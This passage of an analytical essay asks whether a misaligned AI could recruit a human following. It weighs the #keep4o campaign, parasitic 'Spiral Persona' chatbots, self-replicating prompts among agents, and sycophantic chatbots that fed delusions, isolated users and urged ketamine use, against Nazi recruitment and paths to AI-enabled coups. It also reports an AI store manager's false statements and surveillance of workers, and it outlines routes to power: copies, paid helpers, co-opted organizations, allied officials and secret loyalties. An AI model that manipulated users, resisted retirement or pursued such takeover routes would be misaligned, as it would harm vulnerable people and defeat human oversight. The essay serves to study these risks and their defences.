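The 800 million is the campaign's figure for ChatGPT's total users. Campaigners rightly objected that most of them used the free version and could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty could choose it, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with a choice. The rows also overlap, and many supporters lived too far away to attend a vigil. Still, the numbers fall steeply as the acts become more demanding, as they did with the petitions and donations in the experiments on AI and political action.

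The number of posts makes the campaign look bigger than it was, because a few thousand committed people can post a lot. #Keep4o Community (2026) claims more than a million posts in total, but the 6,270 accounts Wu studied wrote about ten original posts each.

They were also effective at least once, when OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for another six months after first trying to remove it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment, mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model wanting it or asking for it, because companies train assistants partly on users' approval, and users who approve strongly enough will object when the company takes the assistant away. If GPT-4o had been seriously dangerous, the six-month delay could have been very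 harmful.

### People who posted for their chatbots

The #keep4o campaigners wanted a product back. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes people who seemed to be working for characters that their chatbots played. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She called the characters "Spiral Personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals. A typical case went roughly like this, though the order and timing varied:

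1. In about April 2025, a user reported that an entity had "awakened" in ChatGPT. The user had often started with a "seed", a prompt from the internet meant to produce such a character. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half of them worked, even on GPT-5.
2. The user introduced the character on Reddit, along with a long manifesto it had written about its own consciousness. The pair then posted together as a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests disappeared from the account.
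3. They began a project. Some spread seeds, and others saved a description of the character, called a "spore", so that it could continue in another conversation or model. Many set up forums or campaigned for AI rights. Some posted manifestos in the hope that companies would train future models on them.
4. In some cases the AI came to write nearly everything on the account, including long exchanges with other users' characters.

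Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025. They multiplied at the start of April, a few days after an update to GPT-4o, and declined in August, when OpenAI first removed the model. She thinks most of the people involved would not have started such a project on their own.

We can't use this to estimate how common the pattern was. Lopez searched for accounts that fitted it, and she couldn't find people who talked to similar characters in private. She names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as strong predictors, but she had no comparison group of other ChatGPT users.

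Her evidence about intent is weaker still. She found few transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the chatbot proposed a manifesto or the user asked for one. She considers whether the characters were deliberately preparing for a takeover, but thinks it more likely that most of the behavior emerged without a plan. This could easily happen when a user who hopes to meet a conscious machine responds eagerly to any hint of one, and the model then produces more hints.

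A reader objected that Lopez's essay said too little about what these people believed. The reader argued that someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped and needs help will naturally post strange texts on its behalf, and saw this as misguided altruism rather than infection by a parasite. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed the sense of importance the chatbot had encouraged, and that a relationship can be parasitic even if the person enters it willingly and means well.

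The reader's objection helps explain how anyone could be recruited to an AI's cause. These users had newly come to believe that their chatbot was conscious, but they probably already wanted to free suffering beings. Lopez says that campaigning for AI rights usually fitted the user's own values. A chatbot that asked for help making paperclips would have had no such value to appeal to. Recruitment therefore still depended heavily on people's existing loyalties, as it did for most of the state propagandists.

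### Does the character spread, or the text?

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas accepts the comparison with parasites but argues that Lopez misidentified the parasite. He says it is a replicating pattern of information that can exist in both people and models. A seed prompt produces a character, the character writes more seed prompts, and the user posts them for others to try. The character is only a symptom that helps the pattern spread, as a cough helps spread a virus.

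The distinction between a character and the text that produces it matters for judging intent, because a character might sincerely express a wish for peace and friendship while the text spreads in a way that harms people. On this view, we learn little about the danger by asking whether the character is kind, and a movement could grow around AI characters without any AI planning it.

Douglas made predictions that people could check in late 2026. Texts that spread through long private relationships should do less harm to the user, because they spread only if the user keeps coming back. Texts that spread through mass posting or training data could do more harm, since their spread depends on the user only until they are published. Distinct varieties should therefore appear within about a year, and their absence would count against the theory.

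Posts associated with Spiralism, the loose belief system around these characters, fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, which cites The Verge. This offers the theory little support, because a text pattern that could easily exist in any model should have persisted after the loss of one. Douglas had allowed that many patterns might disappear because companies replace models so often.

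Such texts also did not spread well among AI agents. NPR (2026) reported that in early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a site where they post and reply to one another, appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 91 percent of the site's myth-related content was in new posts and 9 percent in replies. That looks more like broadcasting than agents converting one another in conversation. The study also attributes the site's coordinated manipulation to human operators.

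*Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a chain message on the same site that told agents to post in a certain forum, save the rule in memory and copy the whole message into everything they wrote. The message spread one step at most. Seven bots produced most of the forum's posts, and activity soon died down when those bots stopped.

### Small congregations

Membership figures for AI-centered religions are scarce and rough. Spiralism has no leader or hierarchy, and nobody keeps a list of members. dev.ua's *AI is becoming a new religion* cites Rolling Stone's estimate of thousands of participants, perhaps tens of thousands. Even the higher figure would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The Link's *Social (Cult)ure* gives no count for Robotheism, whose followers believe they have awakened a god in their chatbots and call themselves "spark bearers". The article attributes their beliefs to "AI psychosis",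 which is too sweeping, since people can hold odd religious beliefs without being ill.

Organized groups for AI rights can be even smaller. The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) claimed in 2025 to consist of three people and seven AIs, according to ITC.ua. The AIs ran on GPT-4o, and the group said it had been founded at their request. One of them, Maya, wrote all or part of many of the group's blog posts. CodeX TechIndex still listed UFAIR as an active nonprofit in Houston in August 2026. UFAIR shows that people will give an AI a formal role in a political organization, but three human members are far too few to count as a movement.

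### Doing what the chatbot says

Most #keep4o supporters defended GPT-4o without any sign that it had told them to. Their press release claims that, after announcing the model's retirement, OpenAI instructed it to describe the switch to its successor as positive. If so, campaigners disregarded those descriptions and blamed OpenAI for them. They were loyal to GPT-4o as they remembered it, but this did not make them obedient to the model.

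The clearest examples of people obeying a chatbot involve delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs, though not all of these people followed dangerous advice.

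*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) shows how a chatbot can weaken the influence of other people. One user who had come to believe that the chatbot was being "tormented" brought it articles and accounts from acquaintances that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that he or she was in danger for discovering a suppressed truth. Chinese thought reform needed prisons and cellmates to isolate people like this, whereas this user could have closed the conversation at any time.

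These cases show that some people will make large sacrifices on a chatbot's advice. They do not show how many, because families and support groups report the disasters, not the users who ignored bad advice. The sacrifices also served no purpose an AI could have had. Torres's ketamine use gained the chatbot nothing, and a person in that condition would be an unreliable agent for anyone.

People can also turn against an AI once they recover. In 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he was creating a new framework for understanding reality. NPR (2026) reports that people harmed by attachment or delusion have since formed a support group. Lopez noticed that users of Spiral Personas often recovered after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie.

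### Losing the model

Many users who were attached to GPT-4o did not transfer that attachment to GPT-5. Although GPT-5 came from the same company and appeared in the same window under the ChatGPT name, they experienced it as a stranger who had replaced a friend. When a leader dies, the state usually keeps its flag, army and schools, and people can transfer their loyalty to the next leader. An AI whose followers are attached to only one model would have to win them over again each time the model is replaced.

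People can become attached to later models too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users mourned the model and called GPT-6.2 inferior. But this seems to be the same problem again, with people losing a newer model they had come to see as a friend.

Some users try to move a companion instead of replacing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were building their own versions before the model was retired. In China, some exported chat histories of more than a million characters and loaded them into programs on their own computers. Others refused because they thought a companion with the same memories in a different system would no longer be the same. An AI that kept a recognizable character across models might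 retain the first group but would probably lose the second.

The company also has a kind of control over the relationship that no outsider has over a human friendship. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, change its behavior or switch a conversation to another model partway through. A misaligned AI that depended on one company's servers could lose its private channels to all its followers at once.

Publishing the weights would remove that protection, because anyone with suitable computers could then run the model and OpenAI could not recall it. Supporters of #keep4o have asked for this, for reasons that have nothing to do with helping a dangerous AI escape. They have little backing so far, and a petition for the weights had only 472 signatures by October 2026. Companies can also meet part of the demand safely. As 量子位 notes, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly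 released models for as long as the company exists, which does not require giving anyone else a copy.

### The larger crowds are on the other side

More people organize against AI than for it, at least in public. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a march past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta that drew as many as 500 people, by the organizers' count. Another 200 marched on Virginia's state capitol to oppose data centers. The vigil for GPT-4o drew just over thirty people.

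Americans voted against data centers in local ballots in November 2026, Political Wire reported. These results are stronger evidence than marches because many more people vote than march. No campaign to protect a chatbot has won nearly as much support.

But someone can oppose a data center because of electricity bills and still use a chatbot every day. The votes are evidence of hostility to data centers more than to AI assistants. Groups such as Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, object to AI more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspect in an attack on Sam Altman had been active on Pause AI's online server. Pause AI and another group, Stop AI, both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

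This hostility makes it harder to defend an AI openly. Some OpenAI staff mocked the #keep4o campaigners, and a person who calls a chatbot a friend at work may expect to be mocked too. One of the women 姜 interviewed, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, had talked to her AI lover almost every night after closing and had never told anyone about the relationship. When the platform deleted him, she did not join the protests because she saw no point in fighting a big company. She spent her nights rereading the old messages until she fell asleep.

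## Could an AI build a following without a state, as some movements did?

Most people who mourned a chatbot did so alone or in small groups, so an AI would have to organize them to build a following. The Nazi Party organized its followers for years without legal power to compel anyone. It won less than 3 percent of the vote in the national election of 1928 and more than 37 percent in July 1932. By January 1933, when Hitler became chancellor, it had about 850,000 members. The terror that followed helps explain why Germans obeyed him, but not why so many had already joined. If a party could grow this large without controlling the police and courts, an AI might be able to as well.

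### Choirs, gymnasts and party members

In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) tested whether the Nazi party spread through Germany's many clubs. This is nearly the opposite of an old theory that the party recruited mainly lonely, uprooted people whom a demagogue could easily sway. The researchers used city directories from the 1920s to count 22,127 associations in 229 towns and cities, leaving out political and religious groups. More than 45 percent were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal-breeding societies. They used a sample of party membership cards to measure how quickly people in each town had joined.

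In towns with more clubs per inhabitant than the median, about 35 of every 1,000 people joined the Nazi Party between 1925 and January 1933, compared with about 28 in the other towns. After adjustment for town size and the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers, a one-standard-deviation increase in club density was associated with a rate of joining at least 15 percent higher.

Some towns might have had both more clubs and more Nazis for another reason, such as strong nationalism. Satyanath and colleagues reply that the number of clubs in the 1920s partly reflected how freely people could organize around the time of the 1848 revolution, whose democratic supporters shared none of the Nazis' racism. The number of clubs in the 1860s, long before the party existed, also predicts how fast people joined it. This makes it more convincing that clubs helped the party recruit, though a town's early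 clubs could have affected its politics in other ways over the next sixty years.

The way the Nazi Party recruited also supports this. Existing members brought in more newcomers where there were more clubs, and clubs mattered most while the party was small. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and recruited many members through those clubs. Another man had thought the Nazis were criminals until he learned that a quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders. Bernhard Rust, who led the party in Hannover, called personal canvassing "the movement's most effective weapon" and wanted branch leaders to look into each member's relatives and colleagues.

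### What Hitler's speeches added

Hitler spoke in public 455 times between March 1927 and March 1933, to a total audience of at least 4.5 million, counting repeat attendees each time. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared how the vote changed in places he visited and in similar places he did not. Most estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and few were statistically significant.

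The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. An emergency decree had cut the campaign to six days, and Hitler's opponent, President Paul von Hindenburg, did not campaign. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. IFLScience reports that the appearances gained him one or two points in the areas where he spoke, but he still lost.

If news of the speeches had won votes everywhere, comparing places would have missed the effect. Selb and Munzert think this unlikely, because the Nazis had little access to the national media and radio was reducing their vote at the time. The rallies may still have brought in members and money, which election results do not show. So the study is good evidence that Hitler did not simply persuade voters to support him through his speeches, but weaker evidence that the party did not need them.

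The party relied on force as well as persuasion. In 1930, Hitler's visits lowered turnout by an estimated 2.4 points, apparently at the Communists' expense, and Selb and Munzert connect this with organized violence against opponents at Nazi campaign events. By 1932, the party's paramilitary storm troopers were so numerous that an army war game suggested they had a good chance of defeating the regular forces. The Nazis therefore show what a movement can do without a state but with plenty of force.

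An AI's lack of storm troopers would not rule out a movement, since other movements have grown even when they were the targets of most of the violence. The American civil rights movement, for example, faced hostile police and the Ku Klux Klan across the South. It drew on existing organizations, especially Black churches and colleges, much as the Nazis drew on clubs.

However, both movements had places to meet, local leaders whom people knew, and members who gave their time. By 1933, the Nazi Party had chapters in more than 1,000 places, and chapter leaders recruited members, collected dues, and organized social and political events. An AI would start with none of this and have to find substitutes.

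### Copies in place of cadres

A party needs years to train thousands of reliable local leaders, while an AI could run thousands of copies of itself as soon as it had the computers. The copies could plan events, answer letters and keep records for much less than human staff would cost.

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has tested some of these skills by putting AI agents in charge of real businesses. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm managed by "Mona", an agent running on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that to hire a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Nazi chapter leaders also spent much of their time finding and organizing people.

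Mona was much worse at running the café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in only $5,700. Some of this spending went on setup, but Mona also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon employee thought it forgot old orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could process at once.

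Luna, an agent that manages the company's shop in San Francisco, had a similar problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

Better memory could fix these mistakes, and models are improving quickly. But better memory would not give the copies Wissner's 25 years in the same gymnastics clubs. In research that Satyanath and colleagues cite, among Nazi members in places without a chapter, those with at least four ties to local associations were 18 times as likely to found one as those with none. A thousand copies of an AI might handle the administration for a thousand chapters and still have no one people trusted in any of the towns.

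Copies also tend to share their weaknesses. If one copy reveals its aim under questioning, investigators can try the same questions on the others. If the copies run on a company's servers, the company may be able to read what all of them write, which no police force could do with a party's local leaders.

### Payment in place of commitment

An AI with money could pay people to do what party members did for free. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. Semafor reports jobs such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. It also describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

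It is often unclear whether an AI is doing the hiring. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. About a third had come in through software connections instead of the website, but a person can use those connections too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a later snapshot of 779 listings, taken on May 31, and found that 676 were labeled as coming from a human and only 72 as coming from an agent or bot. These labels are also unreliable, since nearly every listing in the February data was labeled "human", including those posted through software.

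Some of the best-known stories of AI agents hiring people turned out to be misleading. Several people said publicly that Memeothy, an AI agent credited with founding a religion on Moltbook, had hired them. Artificial Studio (2026), summarizing an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, reports that the three people the journalist interviewed had all contacted the bot themselves. When she wrote to it, the replies took more than a week, which suggested that a person was answering. Futurism's *Liberation Day* found that many other listings looked like marketing, or like requests from ordinary people for help with chores such as laundry.

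RentAHuman's founders say on their Y Combinator page that they are using the site to collect data for AI and robotics companies and to help run an AI-managed laundromat. None of these cases involves an AI recruiting people for a cause of its own.

The February figures suggest that willing people would be easy to find. The 303 listings had drawn 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. But requesters had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker as hired. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for one small job and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. By May, more than half of the listings had been canceled. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that researchers need to repeat such measurements over time and on other platforms before generalizing from them.

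Paying people for a single small task costs far less than paying them to sustain a movement. Paying 850,000 people $25 each would cost about $21 million, or about $1.1 billion if repeated every week for a year, and $25 a week would not pay for much of anyone's time. Nazi Party members, by contrast, paid dues to the party.

Paid workers also need more checking than committed ones, and a requester who has never met the worker has to ask for evidence. In YeckehZaare's snapshot, requesters asked for a photo in 37 percent of listings and for proof of identity in 31 percent. A photo can show that a worker put up posters, but not that the worker argued well for the cause or would come back when the work became dangerous. Russia's army has used large bonuses to recruit people for dangerous work, but few organizations other than states can afford to pay that much.

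Paying people has one advantage for an AI that wants to hide its aim, because workers do not have to share that aim or even know what it is. But the aim becomes harder to hide as the tasks become larger or stranger, and payments leave records.

### An existing organization in place of a party

An AI could work through an organization that already has staff, meeting places and a good reputation instead of building a party. In small-town Bavaria, the Nazis gained a great deal by winning over two local opinion leaders who were active in the fire brigade, the gymnastics association and the theater club. Historians disagree about how often the party planned such takeovers and how often club leaders came to support it on their own, but either way the recruits brought their existing relationships with them.

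Luna, an AI, gave a shop's workers instructions, but its authority over them depended on an organization. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognizes an AI as a person who can hire anyone. The workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who kept arriving late, people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

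Working through an existing organization is probably the cheapest substitute, since someone else already pays for it. It is reliable as long as the AI's requests look like normal business. If an AI manager told shop workers to sabotage a competitor, they could refuse, call the owners or go to the police. An advocacy group would similarly keep its own aims, so an AI adviser could more easily influence which campaigns the group chose than turn it against its members' interests.

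An organization also has many members who might notice something wrong. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists reports that Luna made false statements, monitored employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna was a public experiment that journalists watched closely, so its case is weak evidence of how soon people would notice an AI that was trying to avoid attention.

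### Officeholders in place of a police force

None of these substitutes would let an AI punish people for refusing. It would need an ally who already controlled police or soldiers. Hitler needed such allies too. He tried to seize power by force in 1923, failed, and went to prison. Ten years later, conservative politicians brought him into government. Satyanath and colleagues argue that the Nazi Party's size was essential to its bargaining position, because it gave Hitler mass support and a private army.

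An AI without a mass following would have to offer an officeholder something else, such as money, useful analysis or help against rivals. This could take far fewer resources than organizing a million people, and only a few people would have to know about it. But courts, reporters and rivals watch powerful officials.

Such an ally would also be hard to control. The conservatives who made Hitler chancellor expected to manage him and soon found they could not. An AI would risk the same mistake, since the official would command the police and could have the AI shut down once it was no longer useful. Its best protection would be to become indispensable to the official's government.

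### When a leader needs fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens when leaders depend on AI in this way. They begin by arguing that every past dictator was limited by his need for soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups could refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but officials would not cooperate and workers went on strike, and the new government collapsed within days.

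AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and experts would weaken this limit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group might exploit that:

1. A head of state or a company's leader could replace people with AI systems that openly take orders from that leader alone.
2. Someone involved in building AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while other people put the systems to work in government or the army.
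3. A few people could keep for themselves an AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, designing weapons or breaking into computers.

A mass movement gave Hitler votes, street fighters, administrators and bargaining power. If machines could supply the force and the administration, plotters would need much less from the public. Most people would only have to stay at home, and the plotters would not have to convince them of anything.

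Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with human plotters, but a misaligned AI could benefit from the same change. It would have to win the confidence of one ambitious leader instead of millions of followers. The leader might wrongly believe that the machines were loyal to him. Once he had replaced the people who could have refused his orders, he would have no one to help him if the machines disobeyed.

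The argument depends on machines that can do most of the work of an army and a government, including physical work. Andon's agents had to hire baristas because they could not make coffee themselves. Until machines can replace most soldiers and police, a plotter will need many soldiers and police to cooperate. Even once machines can replace them, engineers would have to build the systems and officials would have to approve them, so there would be chances to stop a coup before it began.

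Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside experts test the systems for secret loyalties, and that several independent bodies share access to the most powerful ones. These measures would also hinder an AI with aims of its own. The tests would be particularly useful, because an AI that secretly served its own aims rather than any person's would also have a kind of secret loyalty.

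### Informers, providers and rivals

An AI that still needed human helpers would have trouble keeping them quiet. Nothing stopped the three people who dealt with Memeothy from telling a reporter what had happened. People who work only for money can also sell what they know. Even after taking power, the Nazi leaders distrusted opportunists, and when applications soared in early 1933, they closed the party to new members to keep it from filling up with them.

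The AI would depend on companies as well. Its provider could withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and banks and marketplaces could close the accounts the AI uses to pay people. If the model's weights were public, the provider could no longer withdraw it, but companies could still close the accounts, and the AI would still need to run on computers that someone owns.

Rival AI systems would be another obstacle, since people can check one chatbot's claims with another. Marketplaces could also use AI to screen the jobs that agents post, though *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that the filters would have to check combinations of tasks that look harmless individually. Either defense could fail, because models trained in similar ways may miss the same things, and someone who already trusts a chatbot may never check its claims with another.

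Weimar Germany offers some evidence that institutions can hold a movement back. In states with more stable governments, Satyanath and colleagues found no link between the number of clubs and how fast people joined the Nazi Party. This suggests that choirs and gymnastics clubs were much less useful to the Nazis in those states, though other differences between the states may explain the result.

The authorities also had some success when they acted early. After Hitler gave an inflammatory speech in February 1925, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public, and many other states followed. Police recorded a marked fall in attendance at Nazi meetings, and the party did badly in several state elections. Those results encouraged the view that Hitler was no longer dangerous, and in March 1927 Bavaria let him speak again.
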